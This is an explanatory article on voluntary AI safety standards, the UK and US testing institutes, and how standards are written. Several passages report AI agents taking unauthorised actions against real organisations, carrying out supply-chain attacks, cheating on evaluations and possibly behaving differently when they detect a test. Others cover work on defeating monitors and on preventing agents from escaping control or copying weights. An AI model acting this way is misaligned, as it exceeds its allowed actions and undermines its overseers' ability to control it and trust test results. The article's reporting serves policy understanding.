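# Voluntary AI Safety Standards and Government Testing Institutes

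## What voluntary standards and testing institutes are

A voluntary AI safety standard is a published document that sets out how to build, test or manage artificial intelligence (AI), and that no law requires anyone to follow. Most rules for safe AI are voluntary. Committees of engineers and government agencies write some of them, and the companies that train AI models (developers) have written many for themselves. Since 2023 governments have also set up testing institutes. These public bodies evaluate advanced AI models and research how to evaluate them, but usually have no power to regulate anyone. The two that matter most for standards are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for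 Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Much of both institutes' work concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

### Standards, codes, promises and laws

In the strict sense a technical standard is a set of precise requirements or definitions that a standards body has agreed by a formal procedure. In ISO/IEC 42001, for example, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC list what an organisation needs to have in place to manage its AI systems. A guideline gives advice and leaves more to the reader's judgement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until February 2027, is a guideline on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives its users beyond what they already know. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has been the US government's term for AI since September 2026.)

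A code of practice describes good conduct for a particular group of firms, often to show them how to comply with a law. The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does this for developers covered by the EU AI Act. The Act binds those developers whether or not they sign the code.

A company commitment is a public promise, usually shorter and vaguer than a standard. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed one with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

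In everyday use, "voluntary standard" also covers guidelines and codes, since a firm can ignore any of them without breaking the law. They differ a good deal in how much an outsider can check. Anyone with access to a company's records can see whether it keeps an inventory of its AI systems, but it is harder to tell whether its board exercises oversight, at least until someone has written down what the board should review.

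### Evaluation, assurance, certification and accreditation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or AI system can do or how it behaves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI built it with CAISSI and ran about 30 frontier models through it. The models were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

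Results like these are measurements rather than verdicts, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) expressly excludes pass/fail tests from its definition of an evaluation. Developers, institutes, academics and specialist companies all run evaluations, but in 2023 the UK government found that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading AI companies, where outsiders could not verify the results.

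Assurance is evidence from tests, audits or certificates that a system meets stated requirements. A firm's own staff can produce it, or the firm can hire consultants and auditors. Certification is narrower, and means written confirmation from a third party, usually a commercial certifier, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certifier or test laboratory is competent. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it in the UK, and in the US NIST runs an accreditation programme for laboratories.

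An auditor who certifies a developer against ISO/IEC 42001 has examined how the company manages its AI, including who is responsible for what, which records exist, and how staff handle a failure. The audit is separate from tests of the model itself, such as DualChem, though a buyer can easily misunderstand this. A buyer can't infer the model's test scores from the certificate or judge the company's management from DualChem scores.

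### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The clearest example of a voluntary standard in the broad sense is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Nobody has to follow it, although some US state lawmakers have since cited it in safe harbours, which protect firms from liability if they followed a named standard.

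The main part of the document is a list of outcomes under four headings, which NIST calls functions. To see what they involve, suppose an insurer wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about claims, and plans to build it on a model rented from a developer.

**Govern** concerns the whole organisation. The insurer would list its AI systems, train its staff, decide who is accountable for each system and make its executives responsible for decisions about risk. It would also need a contingency plan in case the developer's model failed.

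**Map** concerns the context of one system. The insurer would write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what could go wrong and for whom, and how employees will oversee it. The insurer should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Testing is part of **measure**, and the firm acts on the results in **manage**. The first task in NIST's *Manage*, a page of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, is to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST adds that AI may be the wrong solution to a business problem.

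Measure is the most technically demanding of the four functions. Under NIST's *Measure*, a firm first chooses ways to measure its most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. The insurer's most serious risk might be that its chatbot tells a customer a policy covers flood damage when it does not, and a sensible metric would be the share of wrong answers it gives to a few hundred real questions from past customers. The next step in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which contains the full list, is to bring in people who did not build the system, either internal experts or independent assessors, for regular reviews. The *Core* then lists thirteen outcomes on trustworthiness. The insurer would have to document its test questions and tools, show that the chatbot performs well in conditions like those on the live website, keep monitoring it after launch, and examine its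 security, privacy risks, fairness and the environmental impact of training the model. To meet the safety outcome, it would have to show that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance".

The insurer sets this tolerance itself. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, it leaves the organisation to define a reasonable one. If the chatbot misstates the cover in two answers out of a hundred, the framework has no rule for whether that is too many. This is reasonable because the same document has to serve hospitals, banks and toy shops, and an error rate that is acceptable in a toy shop might kill a patient in a hospital.

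The framework has no pass marks or ready-made tests. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people could oversimplify or game the existing measures. The framework also sets no minimum. Its actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may choose some categories and leave out the rest, so a firm that has adopted three items and one that has adopted all of them can both truthfully say they use the framework. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

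### The testing institutes

The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. The founding paper gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The first evaluations were to cover AI systems' ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of systems' safeguards, and the danger of humans losing control of a system.

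The US announced its own, much smaller AI Safety Institute in the same month and placed it at NIST. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put its funding at $10 million and its staff at about a dozen, when the UK institute already had dozens of researchers. The US institute has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tasked it with developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and with helping industry develop voluntary standards.

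The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, and it exempted existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). By late October the centre was using the name CAISSI, but some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In US documents, the names AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI therefore all refer to the same organisation at different times.

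None of these renamings made an institute a regulator. Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in 2024 and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The UK government said from the start that its institute would not determine regulation, designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. An institute can therefore test models, carry out research, and publish its findings and advice, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. Even its testing depends largely on goodwill. The UK institute, for example, began work relying on a pledge by leading companies to give access to their systems.

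The EU's AI Office tests models and works with testing institutes abroad, but unlike UK AISI, it also regulates under the AI Act, so a developer that disregards it runs a legal risk.

Ten governments or blocs with bodies of this kind belong to an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It too has dropped the word "safety", and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In February 2026 its members published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations and of questions still open, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The list is advisory, like the institutes'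 other publications.

### The firm that cannot test

Far more companies use AI than train it. The insurer with its chatbot is a fairly typical adopting firm, meaning a company that uses AI built by others in its own work or products. It buys access to a model over the internet, sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back. Its staff do not see the model's inner workings or training data, and the developer may replace the model with a newer version while the chatbot is in service. The insurer has a compliance officer and some software engineers, but nobody whose job is to evaluate AI. They can and should test the chatbot on old customer questions, but they are not equipped to find out whether a determined fraudster could get it to reveal other customers' details, or how it will behave in situations nobody thought to try.

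In 2023, NIST noted that a developer may measure risk differently from the firm that deploys its model, and may not disclose how it measured. The deploying firm may not realise that its own use of the model carries risks the developer never considered. NIST still advised everyone involved to manage the risk in the systems they develop, deploy or use. This is hard for an adopting firm, because carrying out the map and measure functions thoroughly requires facts that only the developer has and skills that the firm lacks.

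Such a firm has to rely on somebody else's testing, and it has some reason to be wary of the developer's. In 2023 the UK government observed that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency. It also predicted that its new institute, by making advanced AI safer, would "pave the way for increased adoption" in the UK. The prediction appeared in a founding document without supporting evidence, and people who favour different kinds of standards disagree about it.

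### Who should lead

There are four competing views on how AI safety standards and testing should be run. Supporters of institute-led standards want bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI to lead in defining good testing and safe practice, because these bodies have technical expertise and no model to sell. Supporters of developer-led standards want the companies that train the models to lead, because they know the models best and can change their practices as quickly as the technology changes. Advocates of mandatory rules believe companies will drop a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive, so they want legislatures to make standards and testing compulsory. Supporters of independent auditing and certification want private specialists, separate from both the state and the developers, to check AI companies much as accountants check their books.

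## How a voluntary AI standard is written

The four views differ over who should write the rules for safe AI. Several kinds of organization already write such rules. An international standards committee takes years and needs the votes of dozens of countries, while an industry group can publish as soon as its members are satisfied.

### Committees at ISO and IEC

Suppose British insurers want an international standard for testing customer-service chatbots. The obvious place to go is SC 42, the committee on AI that ISO and IEC share. The insurers can't join it, because its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Britain's is the British Standards Institution (BSI). SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024).

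The insurers would first have to persuade BSI to make a proposal. Fort points out that ISO and IEC act on proposals that their members approve, rather than setting their own agenda. The members of SC 42 would vote on whether to take up the work, and several would also have to promise to provide experts for it.

Those experts would then form a working group and write a working draft. They are there for their technical knowledge, though their employers usually pay for their time. Once the group is satisfied with its text, it sends a committee draft to the national bodies, which comment on it, often line by line. The group must address each comment and may need a second or third committee draft before the committee reaches consensus.

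ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on important points from any significant part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, but a few delegations that keep objecting to, say, a maximum error rate can still hold up a draft for months. A committee in a hurry can easily get past such objections by making the wording vaguer.

The next stage is the public enquiry, in which all the national members of ISO and IEC have twelve weeks to vote and comment. Bodies such as BSI also invite comments from anyone in their own country. Each country has one vote. Under the two organisations' joint rules, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only the 39 participating members voted and none abstained, ten votes against would defeat the draft. The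 last stage, approval, is an eight-week vote in which members accept or reject the final text and can no longer change its technical content. The committee can skip this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes.

ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. Committees then typically revise it every five years, though they may start sooner. By August 2024, SC 42 had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. These covered topics such as terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. Fort found that standards bodies had paid little attention to frontier models specifically.

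Fort still considered ISO and IEC more promising than the alternatives. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also writes AI standards, but a disproportionate share of its participants come from the US. Critics of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, complain of lax procedures and politically motivated proposals, and some major US companies have stopped participating.

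### Drafts and public comment at NIST

NIST staff write a draft, publish it free of charge, ask for comments and decide what to change, without a vote. Sometimes they repeat the process. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which advises developers on how to stop people from using their models to cause harm, is a second draft. The US institute published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, when it asked for comments again. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several changes in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that were in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on timing across a model's life. Comments therefore probably have some effect, though the group could not know whether its own letter had led to the changes.

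NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) illustrates what the agency wants from the public. The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests that suit their own use of AI. NIST took comments for 60 days, from August to October 2026, and listed six topics, including the draft's definitions, the kinds of testing the framework handles badly, and what to add or remove. It wanted to hear from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as people who run evaluations. Commenters only had to send an email. NIST warned that it might release their comments and that its staff might use AI to summarise them.

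The draft guidance on uplift, SP 2400-801, is at the start of this cycle. CAISSI issued it on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is harder to measure than a model's score on a set of questions, because researchers have to measure how well people perform. In a typical uplift study, they randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the AI model, and the other has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 30 out of 100 people complete the task with the model and 20 out of 100 without it, the measured uplift is ten percentage points, though with groups of that size the difference could be due to chance.

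The results depend a good deal on choices researchers make beforehand. A model may help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all. Volunteers with an hour's practice may get less out of it than volunteers with a week's. A comparison group with textbooks and a search engine will do better than one with neither, which makes the model look less useful. Laboratories that choose differently can get different results from the same model, which is the main reason to want common guidance. SP 2400-801 is an initial draft, and NIST may change any part of it after February.

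Even a draft can influence other texts. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) is a draft classification of attacks on AI systems with a comment period of less than six weeks. NIST intends its vocabulary to inform other standards. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST asked for comments on another draft, AI 800-2, by 31 March. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers shared their recent findings about the reliability of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out many steps on their own. By July the international network of institutes had based its own guidance on the same draft.

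### Practices agreed among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member firms, and describes practices on which they were starting to agree. The Forum planned to include feedback from outside researchers "where possible".

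The Forum recommends testing the whole product as well as the model, since filters and other safeguards change how the product behaves. It also advises evaluators to phrase each request in several ways. A model may refuse to explain how to make an explosive device but answer a question about homemade fireworks, so a test with only one of those wordings would give a misleading result. In many cases, the Forum says, evaluators should measure how much dangerous information a system supplies beyond what a web search would find, a comparison similar to the one in an uplift study. It recommends publishing some of the test questions so that outside experts can judge the quality of the test, and hiding the rest so that they cannot leak into the training data of later models.

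All of these practices are sensible, and people learn many of them by testing models every day. But the member firms supplied the practices and were also the main audience for them. No outsider had a vote, and a practice that would have embarrassed several members had little chance of being included.

### The institutes' joint guidance

The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote their first guidance document in well under a year. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they discussed what makes a good evaluation. The UK took over as the network's coordinator around the same time, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The institutes followed their February 2026 list of agreed practices with a full document in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*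 (2026). It covers tests that a computer can grade and is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build.

To see what it asks for, suppose the insurer hires a consultancy to compare two models for its chatbot. The consultants should first write down the test's purpose and exactly what they want to measure. Knowing insurance law, for example, is different from being able to explain a policy to a worried customer. They should then look for existing tests that fit, read some of the questions, and check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the two models. They also need to consider whether either model's training data might have included the answers.

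The consultants next try to get a fair performance out of each model, which the network calls capability elicitation. A badly worded instruction can make a good model look poor, so the consultants may adjust their instructions and settings. According to the network, one of the most common and serious mistakes is to keep adjusting until the score looks good on those particular questions. To prevent this, it recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. With 500 questions, the consultants might explore with five, use about 370 for adjustments, and keep the last 125 unseen until the final run. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and the share for adjustments can be smaller when there are a very large number of questions.

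If another AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. The consultants should run each question several times, report how uncertain the result is, and keep full records, including the model version, provider and all settings. The network also wants them to read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model looking up answers online. They should compare their scores with published ones, because a provider may be running a degraded version of a model without saying so.

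The guidance would help the consultants much less with other parts of the job. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, attempting to break a model's safeguards, uplift studies, or testing how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do. Tests of agents are also out of scope, although many of the same practices apply to them. The network lists two open questions that matter to small evaluators in particular: what to prioritise when money is short, and whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice.

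UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers some members have published to open questions. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test should inform and the result that would change it, then starting with light tests and running more thorough ones only if those find something. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about material such as questions on chemical weapons or methods of getting round safeguards. Singapore's institute covers how to test a complete system in realistic conditions, which is closer to what the insurer needs than a test of the model alone. The network plans to focus on agents next.

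### Three models for working with standards bodies

Fort proposed three ways for testing institutes to contribute to international standards and rated each on how quickly it could respond to change, how legitimate other countries would find it, and how much technical expertise it would bring.

| Fort's model | Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
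| 1. Seoul Declaration signatories | Institutes of ten like-minded countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared tests |
| 2. US and China | The US institute and a Chinese counterpart, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| 3. Globally inclusive | SC 42, with institutes as advisers to their national bodies | Low | High | Low | Terminology, technical compatibility |

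The Seoul Declaration in the first row is a statement on AI that these governments signed at a summit in May 2024. Under Model 1, their institutes would agree on standards among themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. Fort expected resistance from China and the established standards bodies, but thought other countries might copy the standards, as they have often copied EU rules. Model 2 would have the more limited aim of building trust between the two leading AI powers. Model 3 would be the easiest to start, since the committee already exists, but would give the institutes the smallest role. The three models could also run at the same time.

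Model 1 has come about in a weaker form. The network's members are the same as the signatories, except that Germany and Italy are missing and Kenya has joined. China is not a member. The ten members have agreed on testing practices, as Fort suggested they could, but they have published advice rather than a formal standard and have set no safety thresholds. Fort also warned that most institutes, and UK AISI in particular, would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could set standards.

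### From a British code to a European standard

One government text on AI security, written mainly by a ministry and a cyber agency, has become a formal standard. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its US counterpart, CISA, published guidelines on developing AI securely, which cyber agencies around the world endorsed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned them into a draft code of practice. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which DSIT opened in May 2024, already included the plan to take the code to an international standards organisation.

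The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew 123 responses, according to DSIT's *Government response on cyber security for AI*. Many respondents wanted help putting the code into practice, so DSIT commissioned a security architect, John Sotiropoulos, to write a guide. Officials from DSIT, NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator reviewed the guide, according to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. When the government published DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in early 2025, it announced that it would submit the code and the guide to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology.

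ETSI published its version that April as a technical specification, which has a lighter approval procedure than a European standard. It contained 13 principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones, for every stage of an AI system from design to retirement. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) pointed out that the principles and stages were identical to those in the British code. ETSI's announcement did not mention the UK, but ETSI then told the magazine that DSIT and NCSC had written "the precursor guidance" and that their work had been "foundational".

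The text then had to pass a ballot of national standards organisations to become a European standard. Hall describes this step from inside DSIT in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. The draft dates from September 2025 and the public enquiry ended on 30 November, according to the Slovenian record of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). ETSI released the finished standard, EN 304 223, in December. techUK, the British technology trade association, reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the UK code will now change to match it.

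The code went from public consultation to European standard in about 19 months, which is quick. It probably helped that ETSI received a nearly complete text, based on principles that many governments had already endorsed. Hall credits DSIT, NCSC and international partners with the original code and does not mention UK AISI, although the institute is part of DSIT. This case is therefore good evidence that a government can get a text through a standards body. It is much weaker evidence about whether a testing institute can, or whether standards on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models would move as fast, since there is less initial agreement on those.

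### Who can afford to take part

An expert who gives one day a fortnight to committee work for three years spends about 78 working days on a single standard, not counting travel. A large developer can spare someone for that, and may gain from having its own methods written into the text. The insurer almost certainly can't spare anyone. A trade association is more likely to represent it, and several associations replied to the British consultation on behalf of their members.

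National bodies are supposed to balance such interests. But Fort notes that most of them are generalists without deep knowledge of AI, so they rely on advice from people in their own country, and the best-informed people may work for the companies with the most at stake. Fort proposes that testing institutes become the national bodies' main advisers on AI, though this would not help countries that have no institute.

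A small firm may also have to pay to find out what a published standard requires, because ISO and IEC finance themselves partly by selling their standards. NIST's guidance is free, and so are ETSI's standards, according to the Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). Commenting on a NIST draft requires little more than the time to write the comment, but the commenter has no vote, and someone has to understand the draft well enough to say something useful.

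### The problem of speed

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are mostly in software. If the trend held, time horizons would double ten times during the three years it might take to write a standard, and models could complete tasks about a thousand times as long when the standard was published as when it was proposed. Waiting five years for the first revision would add almost 17 more doublings.

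Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a model's ability to write software is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will misstate an insurance policy. But the difficulty would remain even if progress were much slower. With one doubling a year, time horizons would still grow eightfold while the committee worked. NIST's procedure is not fast by this measure either. At the current rate, time horizons would grow by about three-quarters during the 90 days for comments on the uplift draft, before NIST even started to revise it.

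The usual solution is to standardise methods and processes, and to keep thresholds in a separate document that is easier to update. A standard for the insurer's chatbot might require the firm to test it on questions that nobody used to build it, have people check the automated grading, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model. Those requirements could stay useful for years, whereas a requirement to score 95% on a particular test could be worthless by the time it is published, because every model on the market might pass. The institutes' network follows this approach. It tells evaluators to check whether a test still separates the best models, but does not prescribe a test or a score.

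Somebody still has to set the thresholds. NIST's risk framework, for example, leaves them to each firm. Fort thought a small group of institutes would be well placed to agree on thresholds for frontier models because it could revise them regularly. The network has not yet tried to do this.

Methods also go out of date, though more slowly. Testing an agent requires decisions that a question-and-answer test does not, such as which tools the agent may use and how to isolate it from other computers. A more basic problem is that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any sign of this in what a model writes. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet know how to measure that. If this became common, test results would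 be unreliable even when evaluators followed the standard exactly.

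## The case for standards led by testing institutes

Testing methods go out of date, and people who constantly test new models are best placed to notice. Few of them sit on standards committees. Many work for developers, but developers, unlike government testing institutes, have a commercial interest in how their own models look. Supporters of the institutes want them to work out good practice with developers first and leave the slower formal standards process for later.

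### What an institute knows

UK AISI has hired technical experts in machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and social science from leading companies and universities. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. These experts could provide the outside advice on AI that Fort found most national standards bodies need.

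Institutes also test models from competing companies, so they can check whether a problem found in one company's model appears in another's. UK AISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the US centre. In 2026, during a routine cybersecurity test at the institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute then investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

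A developer that saw only its own model do this might blame a fault in that model's training, but an evaluator that has seen it in models from two rival companies has good reason to suspect a general problem and recommend precautions to everyone.

Some knowledge relevant to testing is available only to governments. In October 2024 UK AISI argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. For example, intelligence officers might know that a terrorist group has the ingredients for a chemical weapon but keeps failing at one step of production. Evaluators with security clearance could check whether a model helps with that step. A company working from published research might concentrate on steps the group has already mastered.

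However, an institute may be unable to give its reasons in a public standard. Developers would then have to trust that a particular test matters, and standards bodies in other countries would have even less basis for judging whether it does.

### From test results to common practice

An institute can publish advice as soon as its staff and partners agree on it. On 21 July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Two days later it announced that the international network had completed its guidance, which includes advice to read transcripts for signs of cheating. The network must have drafted most of that text earlier, so the July findings can't have been the reason for the advice, but UK AISI was coordinating the network while encountering cheating in its own evaluations. If it had instead proposed a standard to SC 42 that week,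 publication would probably have been years away.

Institutes can also spread a method by giving away the software for it. UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, in April 2024. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which explains the rest of its testing system and links to the code that is public. UK AISI wrote it for anyone from a researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation that wants to copy the whole system and is "building their own AISI".

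Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, some of them in the US. They think it could become the industry standard and make it much cheaper to start a testing firm. If that happened, the institute would be setting common practice without a vote, because evaluators in a hurry tend to keep a tool's default settings. This would spread good methods efficiently, but it would also spread mistakes, and evaluators who all used the same tool would be less likely to spot an error by comparing results.

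Finally, institutes have public standing. The UK government intends to use UK AISI's findings to inform policy and guide its work with developers, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A consultancy with equally good testers would find it harder to get ministers, intelligence agencies and five competing companies to discuss the same draft.

### The UK programme of October 2026

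In 2023 the British government mainly asked companies to describe what they were already doing. It encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before that year's summit, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. By 2026 it wanted a more active role, and on 22 September the Prime Minister told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reported the speech as an offer of international leadership.

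*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which UK AISI published on 12 October 2026, discusses the institute's role in standards. It identifies two connected problems: AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

The change in timing matters because much of the institutes' work has been testing models shortly before release. Suppose a developer lets an unfinished agent work on its computers overnight, and the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's network. The harm is done before there is a finished model to test. To prevent it, the developer needs good habits in its daily work, which an institute can't supply by examining only the final product.

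UK AISI had some experience of this problem, both from testing other organisations' controls and from running its own agents. In July it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI systems. Its agents then misbehaved during the cybersecurity test, and on 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. An institute that has had such an accident is not an obvious authority on preventing them, but UK AISI has had to repair its own controls, and it told the public what had happened.

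Under the October programme, UK AISI aims to identify the technical practices and controls that frontier developers need most urgently, and to work with developers, governments and technical bodies such as CAISSI to establish them as best practice. The results "could later inform formal technical standards". The British code on AI security took roughly the same route to ETSI, but the institute would start with newer, less settled practices.

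The institute says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements, which it has no power to do, and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. There is also a respectable argument for keeping standards voluntary at this stage. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a lack of consensus on which AI risks are most pressing, and great uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do, how to evaluate them and what the law should require. Developers also know more about their systems than governments do. The think tank did not regard these difficulties as a reason to do without legislation, since it was advising ministers on how to write an AI bill. Supporters of institutes can still use them to argue for settling the practices first, because mistakes in voluntary guidance can be corrected in a new version, whereas correcting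 an act of Parliament may take years.

Ministers have kept the option of legislation open. The day UK AISI published its programme, the government announced wider measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would extend two pilots in which AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. It would also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight. It would look at how to identify and report near misses, and UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work on how to respond to incidents involving agents.

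The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that the government would not rely on law alone. He appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The possible legal changes concerned the hospitals and utilities that AI might harm, while the work on developers' own practices remained voluntary.

### The US initiative on agents

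The US centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, when its name was still CAISI. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out the plan, which has three pillars:

- helping industry to lead the development of standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies;
- encouraging open-source protocols for agents, which a community of programmers writes and maintains;
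- researching the security and identity of agents, so that more sectors of the economy can trust them.

A protocol is a set of rules that lets different programs exchange messages. If the insurer's agent arranges car repairs and a garage's agent takes bookings, the two need a protocol for exchanging dates and prices. The garage also needs to confirm the other agent's identity, meaning that it acts for the insurer and has authority to approve a £2,000 repair. Without common standards, the insurer might be able to deal only with garages that bought their software from the same supplier.

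Companies have a commercial reason to cooperate on interoperability standards, since customers avoid products that don't work with anything else, so it makes sense for industry to lead on them. Companies have less commercial reason to support an expensive rule on what to do when an agent misbehaves in training, especially if competitors might ignore it.

### The US practices for incidents

In October 2026 CAISSI addressed misbehaving agents directly, together with the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

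The agencies first define the "SI control incident" they are trying to prevent. In such an incident, an agent takes significant action that nobody told it to take, and the action compromises the operator's limits on the agent or ability to oversee it. If an attacker tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. An unauthorised payment can qualify even if the agent hasn't broken into any computer. A near miss is an event that stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

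Preparation starts with familiar rules of computer security. A developer should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, and tell it clearly where the task ends. Where possible, the agent should work on computers set up for a single use and connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. The agencies want developers to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring.

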